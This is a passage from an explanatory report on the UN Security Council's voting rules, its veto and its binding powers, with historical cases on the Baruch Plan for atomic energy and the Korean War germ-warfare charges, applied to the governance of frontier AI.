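# The UN Security Council, Emerging Technologies and Frontier AI: Past Cases and the Effect of the Veto

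## How the Council votes and when it binds

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can make decisions that every member state must carry out, and it can enforce them with sanctions or armed force. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can mostly only make recommendations. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any permanent member can veto a proposal by voting against it. The Council has dealt with dangerous new technology almost since its first meetings, beginning with atomic energy in 1946, and has held meetings on artificial intelligence since 2023.

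"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One risk is misuse: a state, a criminal group or a single person might use such a model to attack a power grid's computers or overcome the technical obstacles to making a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A third is military rivalry, because governments are building AI into targeting and weapons while competing for the chips and data behind it, and each has a reason to refuse limits that its rivals might ignore. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a nonprofit that follows the Council's work, covers all three risks. Some permanent members are developing military AI, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations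 Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) predicts that they will resist its regulation.

### Nine votes and no veto

The rules come from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. The General Assembly elects the ten non-permanent members for two-year terms, and a retiring member cannot stand for immediate re-election. The five members elected on 3 June 2026 take their seats in January 2027, according to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* (2026).

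Under Article 27 each member has one vote. Procedural matters need nine votes in favour, whoever casts them. Everything else needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, that phrase would require all five to vote yes. The Council has long read it more loosely, and counts a permanent member that abstains or stays away as concurring. The working rule is therefore nine votes in favour and no permanent member against. Three invented tallies show how it operates:

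| Draft | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 elected members | 4, including 2 permanent members | Passes |
| B | 14 | 1 permanent member | 0 | Fails by veto |
| C | 8 | 1 permanent member | 6 | Fails for want of nine votes |

Draft A passes with nine votes in favour, the minimum, although two permanent members abstain. Draft B has the support of almost the whole Council but fails because a permanent member votes against it. A permanent member also votes against Draft C, but this does not count as a veto because the draft has fewer than nine votes in favour and would have failed anyway. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) uses the word only for a negative vote that defeats a draft with at least nine votes in favour. Because a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, any seven members can block one by abstaining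 together, and the five permanent members need the votes of four elected members even when they agree.

Without the veto, there would have been no United Nations. Every member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, so limiting the veto to five states in one sense narrowed that power. Smaller states still fought it at the San Francisco conference of 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He tore up his own copy of the draft to make the point. Changing the rule now would require a Charter amendment ratified by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members.

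By the end of 2025 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and later Russia cast 155, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private votes on the choice of Secretary-General. Neither France nor the United Kingdom has used its veto since December 1989. The other three have used theirs more often recently, and the seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft on the Strait of Hormuz, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

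Vetoes on general subjects are rare. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes*, by Sievers and Daws, lists 58 draft resolutions that vetoes blocked between 2000 and September 2025. Of these, 37 concerned Syria or the wider Middle East, including the Palestinian question. Only three dealt with themes not tied to a single country: climate and security, foreign terrorist fighters, and weapons of mass destruction in outer space. A draft that a permanent member is sure to oppose often never comes to a vote, so the small number of vetoes does not show that permanent members let thematic drafts through.

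### What makes a decision binding

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Whether a passage in a resolution is a decision depends mostly on its verb. Members must comply with what the Council "decides", while anything it "calls upon" them to do is a recommendation. A single resolution often contains both. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, warned in its 1971 opinion on Namibia against settling the question mechanically. It said the answer depends on the wording, the discussions that led to the text, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and the circumstances generally.

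Most of the Council's undoubtedly binding measures rest on Chapter VII of the Charter, its enforcement chapter. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace, or aggression by a state. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade embargoes or the cutting of communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers these inadequate, it may turn to military action under Article 42. The same measures are available whichever Article 39 finding the Council makes, so it has little reason to choose the graver ones. By 2019 it had found an act of aggression only four times.

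Chapter VII also overcomes an objection governments would raise, that AI laboratories on their own soil are a domestic matter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. If a Charter obligation conflicts with one under another treaty, Article 103 gives the Charter precedence. The Council has sometimes used these broad powers to impose standing rules on all states, as in resolution 1540 of 2004, a practice lawyers call Council legislation.

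Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, is milder. Its most useful provision here is Article 34, which lets the Council investigate disputes, and situations that could cause friction between states, to determine whether they are likely to endanger peace. The Council need not find a threat to the peace first. It invoked the article by name in 1946, when it sent a commission to look into incidents on Greece's frontiers, and again in 1948 over Kashmir. More recent inquiries, such as the one it requested in 2013 into crimes in the Central African Republic, rest on the same power without naming the article. Security Council Report suggests in its technology study that a dispute between states over who carried out a cyber operation could qualify. The veto applies here too, because Article 27(3) treats decisions under Chapter VI as substantive.

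Article 26 separately makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments". The Council can only submit such plans to the member states, which limits the article's use as a basis for a technology treaty. The Council has also hardly tried to draw them up. It set up a commission on conventional arms in 1947, but the commission fell apart when the Soviet Union withdrew in 1950, and the Council dissolved it in 1952.

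### Why the wording covers new technology

The 1945 UN Charter refers to effects and does not specify the means that cause them. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force without naming any weapon, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". Article 39 does not limit a "threat to the peace" to armies or violence, and Security Council Report describes the finding that such a threat exists as a political judgment that leaves the Council wide latitude.

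The Council used that latitude in resolution 2177 of 2014, when it determined that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was "a threat to international peace and security". A dangerous AI system with no government behind it would be no stranger a case, since the virus had no author and no hostile intent. The precedent is limited, however, because the Council followed its finding with appeals to states for help and open borders, and imposed no sanctions. In resolution 2532 of 2020, it used weaker wording for COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI. The Council can therefore bring a new kind of danger under Article 39, but it may also decline to. The NYU Center on International Cooperation considers the question of how Article 39 applies to AI underdeveloped.

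The Charter's enforcement articles cover some measures involving modern technology more clearly than others. Article 41 mentions postal, telegraphic and radio links "and other means of communication", and some lawyers read that phrase as covering digital networks. An embargo on advanced chips would not depend on that reading, since the article expressly permits the interruption of economic relations. It is less clear whether the Council could authorise a forcible cyber operation under Article 42, which refers to action "by air, sea, or land forces". The answer depends on whether one gives more weight to those words or to their purpose.

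### From an informal talk to a resolution

Most of the Council's work does not produce binding decisions. In April 2024, it held 29 public meetings, 22 of which were briefings, issued five press statements and adopted one resolution (UN Security Council, 2024). The forms of meeting and text below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and the power to block them varies by form.

| Form | What comes of it | Who can block it |
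|---|---|---|
| Informal (Arria-formula) meeting | Discussion, with no formal outcome | Nobody; one member is enough to convene it |
| "Any other business" in closed consultations | A private exchange among the fifteen | Nobody, in the ordinary course; any member may raise a subject |
| Formal meeting or debate | Statements on the official record | Seven members acting together, if the agenda goes to a vote |
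| Presidential statement | An agreed text, generally not binding | Any of the fifteen members |
| Resolution | Recommendations or binding decisions | Any permanent member, or seven members acting together |

Arria-formula meetings began in 1992, when a Bosnian Croat priest wanted to tell members about the war in his country and the Council had no suitable format for hearing him. Thompson (2025) told the Council in *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Executive Director, Security Council Report* that a similar need produced the informal interactive dialogue in 2008. This is a closed meeting at which members can talk with outside parties. Members used it in 2009 to discuss Sri Lanka, which was not on the Council's agenda, and again on 2 September 2026 to discuss AI.

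"Any other business" is a standing item at the end of the Council's closed consultations. It lets a member bring up a matter the Council has never formally agreed to consider. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2016) counted 56 substantive discussions under this item in 2015, more than double the number a year earlier. The item is now called "Other matters", and the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current guide to working methods, encourages members to give a day's notice before using it. This may well be the quickest way to raise a sudden AI incident in the Council, but nothing said there appears on the public record.

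Under Rule 2 of the Council's rules of procedure, the president must call a formal meeting at any member's request. The meeting opens with the adoption of its agenda, and if a member objects, the Council votes on it. Adopting it takes nine votes, and the veto does not apply. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates the standard book on the subject, describes how ten members used Rule 2 to ask for a briefing on human rights in North Korea. The Council then had to hold a procedural vote on that subject four times between 2014 and 2018. Members can also avoid a dispute over the agenda by using an existing agenda item. In January 2018, when the United States wanted to discuss unrest in Iran, the Council met under "The situation in the Middle East" and no member forced a vote.

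Presidential statements need the consent of all fifteen members, so an elected member has the same power to block one as the United States or China, even if the proposal would have passed as a resolution. Sanctions committees decide whose assets states must freeze and who may receive an exemption. Every Council member sits on each committee, and the committees decide by consensus, so a single objection can keep a name off a list. Members must also agree on who chairs the committees. In 2025 they did not do so until 29 May, and Thompson called the result a serious disruption of the committees' work. If a binding AI regime relied on such a committee, any Council member could block its later decisions, even though the founding resolution had avoided a veto.

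A permanent member can block a resolution without casting a veto, and this leaves almost no record. The member tells others, or lets them assume, that it will vote no, and the sponsors weaken the draft or drop it. Diplomats call this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto. The way drafts are negotiated makes it easy. According to a 2019 description by Security Council Report, France, the United Kingdom or the United States would typically write a text and clear it with the other two, then negotiate with China and Russia, and only then show it to the elected members, often close to the day of the vote. A threat leaves a written record only if someone circulates the draft as a Council document. In 1999 NATO states went to war over Kosovo without asking for the Council's authorisation because they expected a Russian and perhaps a Chinese veto, so no veto was recorded. Threats can also be bluffs, and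 sponsors can misread them. When China and Russia vetoed sanctions on Zimbabwe in 2008, the sponsors may have misjudged their readiness to do so.

### What a veto cannot stop

A permanent member cannot use its veto to keep a subject off the agenda, because that decision is procedural. The Council has come to treat several other matters as procedural too, including inviting a briefer, suspending a meeting and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. It held only five procedural votes between 1993 and 2013, but ten in the following five years, seven of them about the agenda.

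On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 by consensus. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among its 83 sponsors. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto by a permanent member, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first but has no duty to explain itself, though every such state has so far chosen to speak. The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025. Security Council Report concludes that the initiative has not curtailed the use of the veto. The debates do create a public record of the reasons for vetoes and give the Assembly a regular occasion to take the matter further.

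The older way for the General Assembly to act when a veto blocks the Council is "Uniting for Peace", a procedure the Assembly created in resolution 377 (V) of November 1950, during the Korean War. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting, the Assembly may take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly by nine votes, and no veto applies. It has done so eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly has invoked the procedure itself five times. Its recommendations need a two-thirds majority and are not binding. It has recommended military action in this way only once, in 1951 over Korea, and scholars still disagree on whether it was doing more than endorsing what the Council had already decided.

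The Assembly does not strictly need the procedure. Under Article 12 of the Charter, it should make no recommendation on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but in practice the two bodies now work on the same crises at the same time. In December 2016, with the Council split over Syria, the Assembly set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, created six months later. The Assembly can thus vote to gather evidence about a dangerous technology, or to set standards that willing states adopt, without facing a veto, but it cannot impose compulsory sanctions.

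### The duty to abstain

The Charter contains one limit on the veto itself. Under the last clause of Article 27(3), a party to a dispute, whether a permanent or an elected member, "shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI. States observed this rule in the early years, and the Council's official record of its practice lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, by India, the United Kingdom and Egypt. States then stopped observing it, and one scholar counted sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was the last member to cite the rule as its reason for not voting, in 1960, on a resolution about Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

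When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member argued that it should have abstained as a party to the dispute. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been wary of setting a precedent they would one day have to follow. Elected members have since been more willing to make this argument, and Norway told Russia after its veto of February 2022 that it should have abstained. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, an agreement among world leaders on reforming the UN, member states called for full adherence to Article 27(3) of the Charter, which contains the abstention rule. No permanent member has yet changed its conduct. The rule is also hard to interpret, because the Charter does not define a "dispute" or a "party" to one, and the Council often leaves unclear which chapter a resolution falls under.

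The duty to abstain does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member that always observed it could still veto the Council's strongest measures. If another state accused a permanent member of launching an AI-enabled attack, and the matter counted as a dispute, the accused member would have to abstain from a vote on an Article 34 investigation. It could still veto any sanctions that the findings might justify.

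## Atomic energy, 1946–1948

In its first resolution, on 24 January 1946, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of limiting nuclear energy to peaceful uses. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for such a body in November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union agreed to it that December. The Commission's members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council, which had only six elected seats until the 1960s. It reported to the Council, which could also give it directions on matters of security. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI and other dangerous inventions, the Soviet Union had insisted on this role for the Council. Soviet diplomats thought that both the Assembly and the Council favoured the United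 States, the Assembly even more so, and they had a veto in the Council.

The Assembly asked for proposals on four subjects: the exchange of basic scientific information, controls to keep atomic energy peaceful, the removal of atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national arsenals, and safeguards against cheating, including inspection. The work was to proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The resolution did not settle whether disarmament or safeguards should come first, and in June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union gave opposite answers within five days of each other.

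### Baruch's plan: control first

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his government's plan on 14 June. President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted for the State Department that spring. They thought inspectors could not adequately police a nuclear industry in national hands, so they wanted an international body to own the dangerous parts. They also wanted to spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

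The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called this body the International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, control the world's uranium and thorium, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power under its licence. This division was meant to make inspection easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully produce bomb material, an inspector who found anyone else producing it would not have to prove what it was for.

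American disarmament would come late in the sequence. States would first agree on a charter for the Authority, which would then take over in stages set out in the charter. One of its earliest tasks would be a complete survey of uranium and thorium supplies. Once the whole system was working, with penalties in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch added that all this was subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could still reject the treaty.

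Baruch's main addition to the consultants' scheme was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. He warned that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for a long debate. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he confined the exception to atomic energy. He did not explain how this exception would fit with Article 27 of the Charter. The Soviet Union would have had to agree to any surrender of the veto by the permanent members, whether by treaty or by amending the Charter.

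### Gromyko's answer: prohibition first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a draft convention. Its parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and keeping them, and to destroy all stocks, which only the United States then had, within three months of the convention taking effect. Violations would count as crimes against humanity, which each state would punish under its own laws. Measures to ensure compliance would come after the ban, according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, the department's scientific information office.

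The Soviet plan would keep the veto. Gromyko stressed unanimity in his speech but did not explicitly raise the veto, according to a secret cable sent that evening, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). By the end of July he was openly defending the Council's role. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his complaint that others had misread the Soviet plan as leaving punishment to national governments alone. He said the Council could impose sanctions and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

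The Soviet position on inspection then softened. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within "the Security Council system", as the historian David Holloway recounts from Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make their daily decisions by majority vote, but he would not accept majority rule over sanctions.

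### From the Commission to the veto

Baruch forced a decision before the end of 1946. On 30 December the Commission adopted its first report, which contained most of his principles, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported from the meeting that Gromyko objected to the phrase "within the framework of the United Nations organization" because he wanted control to operate within the framework of the Security Council. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have put the area of agreement on record, but dropped the idea. The vote took place in the Commission, where no member had a veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as an effective veto.

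The Council debated the report early in 1947 and in March asked for a second. That June the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of nuclear facilities that would remain under national control, and the majority judged this inadequate. In its third report, which reached the Council in May 1948, the Commission declared a deadlock and proposed suspending its work.

The United States now planned for a Soviet veto and may have wanted one on the record. The State Department (1948) instructed its delegation to have the Council deal with the matter before July, when Ukraine would take over the presidency, followed by the Soviet Union in August. The delegation was to propose that the Council approve the majority's plan. If the Soviet Union vetoed this, a friendly member would propose sending the reports to the General Assembly, and the United States would argue that this was a procedural matter.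 In the "unlikely event" that the Soviet Union voted yes, the Council was to adjourn while the delegation waited for new instructions.

The department also feared a "double veto", in which a permanent member first vetoes the finding that a question is procedural and then vetoes the question itself. To prevent this, it planned to have the Soviet delegate told that the reports would go to the Assembly whatever the Council did.

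According to the United Nations record, Gromyko restated the Soviet case on 16 June that the Commission's task was to prepare proposals for the Security Council, with the prohibition of atomic weapons coming before international control. On 22 June nine members voted for the American draft, but the Soviet Union vetoed it and Ukraine also voted against it. Canada then proposed the transmittal alone, which passed as resolution 52 by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

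The Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 on 4 November 1948. It also asked the permanent members and Canada to look for common ground and the Commission to continue its work. By the following year, according to the United Nations record of another Council debate, a French delegate described a Canadian draft resolution as a way for the Council to fulfil its only remaining responsibility in the matter. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in October the six governments reported that their differences were fundamental. The Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, can carry out inspections and refer violators to the Council, but it has no monopoly over dangerous plants, and permanent members can veto Council action on its referrals.

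### Did the veto kill the plan?

The draft resolution that the Soviet Union vetoed in 1948 would have approved the majority's findings as the "essential basis" for a control system and sent the reports to the Assembly. It ordered no state to do anything. Had it passed, governments would still have had to write a treaty, and the Soviet Union could still have refused to sign. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a recent forum post that presents the episode as a parallel to an AI pause, describes the Soviet Union as blocking the plan itself in the Security Council, which greatly overstates what the veto stopped.

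Baruch's attack on the veto may not fully explain why the negotiations failed in 1946, because the two sides also disagreed about how to ban atomic weapons. Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major point of divergence at the December meeting, but his own report shows that Gromyko was still demanding an early ban, while the majority insisted on making any ban part of a comprehensive control treaty.

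Several Americans thought at the time that Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if a state broke the treaty, no veto could stop the others from responding as they saw fit, even by going to war. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. The Commission's majority partly conceded the point by writing in its report that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence. Wallace's argument is hard to fault where the violator is a great power, since punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war under any voting rule. It is weaker where a permanent member is shielding a smaller state, because a veto can then block sanctions well short of war. In any case, Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he had little room to retreat.

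The American monopoly on the bomb did more damage. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. With its forces in Europe shrinking, it saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. Many officials also expected the United States to stay ahead for years, which gave them little reason to trade away its lead. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

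Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". A recollection that late is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the date of the programme and with the cables, in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, take great care over wording. Holloway warns against reading that care as a wish for agreement, since Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly.

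The two sides also disagreed over who had to give something up first. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose this information at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have obtained the information and then withdrawn partway through. Gromyko's draft had the opposite fault, since it required the United States to destroy its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

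Inspection made the problem worse, because a list of Soviet plants would also have served as a list of targets. Soviet leaders had reason to fear an attack, since those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb included American generals such as Curtis LeMay. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington was likely to look like a threat in Moscow.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the plan, and look instead to unlikely changes in circumstances, such as military parity between the two powers or Stalin's death in 1945. They caution that this is a single case and that historians have written far less about the Soviet side. The order of concessions best explains why neither government could accept the other's draft,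 while Stalin's programme is the main reason to doubt that a fairer order would have helped. The veto matters less than either, because it gave the Soviet Union a second way to refuse a treaty that it could already refuse by not joining.

### What writers on AI take from it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some find encouragement in the Baruch Plan even though it failed. Zaidi and Dafoe stress how much the range of politically serious ideas widened after 1945, when influential people in the only state with the bomb considered giving it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control while admitting how much sovereignty states would have to give up. Guerreschi, in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, wants a powerful intergovernmental organisation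 and expects a more inclusive treaty-making process to avoid the Baruch Plan's failures. According to Guerreschi, the campaign now seeks a treaty between the United States and China that President Trump would help to lead.

Those who treat the Baruch Plan as a warning disagree about what went wrong. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 work that Hatz reviews, say that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see any AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames states' reluctance to surrender sovereignty and recommends designing AI agreements to make that surrender easier. Both explanations date from the original dispute. Molotov denounced the plan in 1946 as a way to preserve the American monopoly, while the American delegate Philip Jessup told the Council in 1948 that the Soviet objection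 was really about sovereignty. The order of concessions in Baruch's speech supports the explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues more strongly, although Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors shows that sovereignty was also a real concern.

Other writers doubt that the comparison helps at all. The Commission's scientists had found that nuclear fuel could come only from uranium and thorium, which gave an international authority something physical to control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that people can copy AI knowledge and trained models without limit, and that even advanced chips may not remain a bottleneck. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies build most AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and that outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than an advance in AI. Hatz replies that such differences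 can make a comparison useful, because it is worth learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Boudreaux and colleagues also explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. By then, they argue, each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb out of other hands. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

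## Biological weapons allegations

In 1952, the Security Council took up a charge that American forces were spreading disease in Korea, where an American-led force was fighting under the UN flag against North Korea and China. The Soviet Union was arming both countries. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war, but the United States had not ratified it, and no treaty banned making or keeping such weapons.

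### The Korean War charges

On 22 February 1952 North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China backed the charge, and its foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, soon claimed that 448 American aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over north-east China within six days. Leitenberg (2016) recounts in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* that both governments refused repeated offers of on-site inquiries from the Red Cross and the World Health Organization. They instead received two delegations from Soviet-controlled bodies. The British scientist Joseph Needham chaired the second, which published a 669-page report. Needham acknowledged to the press that the group had not tried to corroborate the evidence its hosts gave it.

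The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, raised the subject in the Council on 18 June, while he was its president. He proposed that all states join the Geneva Protocol, which embarrassed the United States. Two days later the American delegation submitted a draft resolution, *Question of Request for Investigation of Alleged Bacteriological Warfare* (1952). It asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate with the help of scientists of international reputation, and called on the governments concerned to let the investigators enter and move freely. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* explains that the Americans wanted to seize the initiative because the allegations had succeeded as propaganda.

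Malik failed to persuade the Council to invite China's communist government and North Korea to the debate. Neither had a seat in the UN, where the Nationalist government in Taiwan still represented China. The Council then rejected his draft on the Protocol, and he refused to take further part in the discussion. On 3 July ten members voted for the Red Cross investigation, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

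The United States immediately introduced a second draft, which condemned the spreading of the charges and declared that the Council must presume them false. On 9 July nine members voted for it, Pakistan abstained and the Soviet Union vetoed it too. The UN Security Council's *Five Hundred and Ninetieth Meeting* (1952) records the arguments. Gladwyn Jebb, the British delegate, conceded that the charges could not be proved absolutely false without an on-site investigation, but argued that the Soviet refusal to allow one justified presuming them false. Malik had attacked the Red Cross and the World Health Organization as biased. Jebb replied that Malik had suggested no other investigator, although the International Court of Justice, for example, could have appointed a commission. The American delegate, Ernest Gross, said he had known the veto was coming and had wanted the vote anyway.

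Jebb's presumption turned out to be right, but it is a poor general rule because a government can have innocent reasons for keeping inspectors out. In the atomic talks, for example, the Soviets feared that a list of plants would serve as a list of targets. The first veto probably did not stop an investigation, since the draft "called upon" governments to cooperate, which is the language of recommendation, and the two governments whose territory investigators needed to enter had already refused. The veto mainly spared them from having to refuse the Council openly.

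### What the archives showed

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents, most of them from the spring of 1953, just after Stalin's death. In one, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that it had been misled and that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious". In others, Soviet advisers who had served in North Korea described how they helped fabricate evidence.

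There was reason to be cautious about the papers, since someone had copied them by hand in a closed Moscow archive and they carried no stamps or signatures. They also came out of a power struggle in which Lavrentii Beria, the security chief, was collecting accusations against a rival, and Soviet security officials were experienced at extracting false testimony. Weathersby, in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, still judged them credible because they were too complex and too consistent with other sources to forge easily, and because the new leaders acted on them by ending the campaign. She doubted the claim that Moscow had been deceived. Files available through ordinary research show that in March 1952 Andrei Gromyko, by then deputy foreign minister, was already preparing ways for North Korea to turn the Red Cross away.

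Later evidence came from Wu Zhili, who ran the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea. A Chinese journal published his memoir in 2013, five years after his death. In it he called the affair a "false alarm". His laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria on the insects that soldiers collected from the snow, and he could find nobody who had fallen suspiciously ill. After he reported this, his commander accused him of working for the Americans. Wu later sent an assistant on a five-day trip to fetch plague cultures, so that he would have something to show the visiting commissions. In 2010 a Russian state archive had published the full text of Mao's February 1952 telegram to Stalin, along with Stalin's reply promising support.

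Leitenberg also argues from American records that the only biological agent the United States had produced as a weapon by the end of the war was wheat rust, a crop disease that neither China nor North Korea ever mentioned. The first agent for use against people was ready late in 1954, over a year after the armistice. Some historians still disagree. Endicott and Hagerman, in *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, pointed out that Leitenberg had softened his own conclusions about the twelve documents and accepted that they left questions open. They were responding to the evidence available in 1998, and most of what has appeared since supports Leitenberg. It is still unclear who first decided to plant insects in the snow. The Chinese and North Korean governments have never withdrawn the charge.

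### Article VI and its weakness

The Biological Weapons Convention filled the gap the Geneva Protocol had left. The General Assembly approved it on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none with one abstention (Tuzmukhamedov, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*). It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the Convention does not forbid research, an inspector has to judge what an activity is for. Baruch's plan of 1946 tried to spare inspectors that judgement by giving an international authority sole charge of dangerous nuclear work.

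Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should contain "all possible evidence", and every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the complaint procedure as a right to request an investigation. The Council may refuse the request or do nothing after a short debate.

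Some negotiators foresaw that a permanent member could veto an inquiry into itself or an ally. A British draft of 1969 would have sent complaints of biological weapons use to the Secretary-General for investigation and left the Council to deal with the findings. Another proposal was for the permanent members to promise not to veto investigations, even if they kept the veto over what followed. The treaty included neither idea, so a permanent member can still block such an inquiry, and several governments have since called this unfair.

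The first serious test came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States raised its suspicions the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States never complained to the Council, where a Soviet veto would have been almost certain. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The Soviet Union had been running a very large secret weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official copies.

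### The Secretary-General's mechanism

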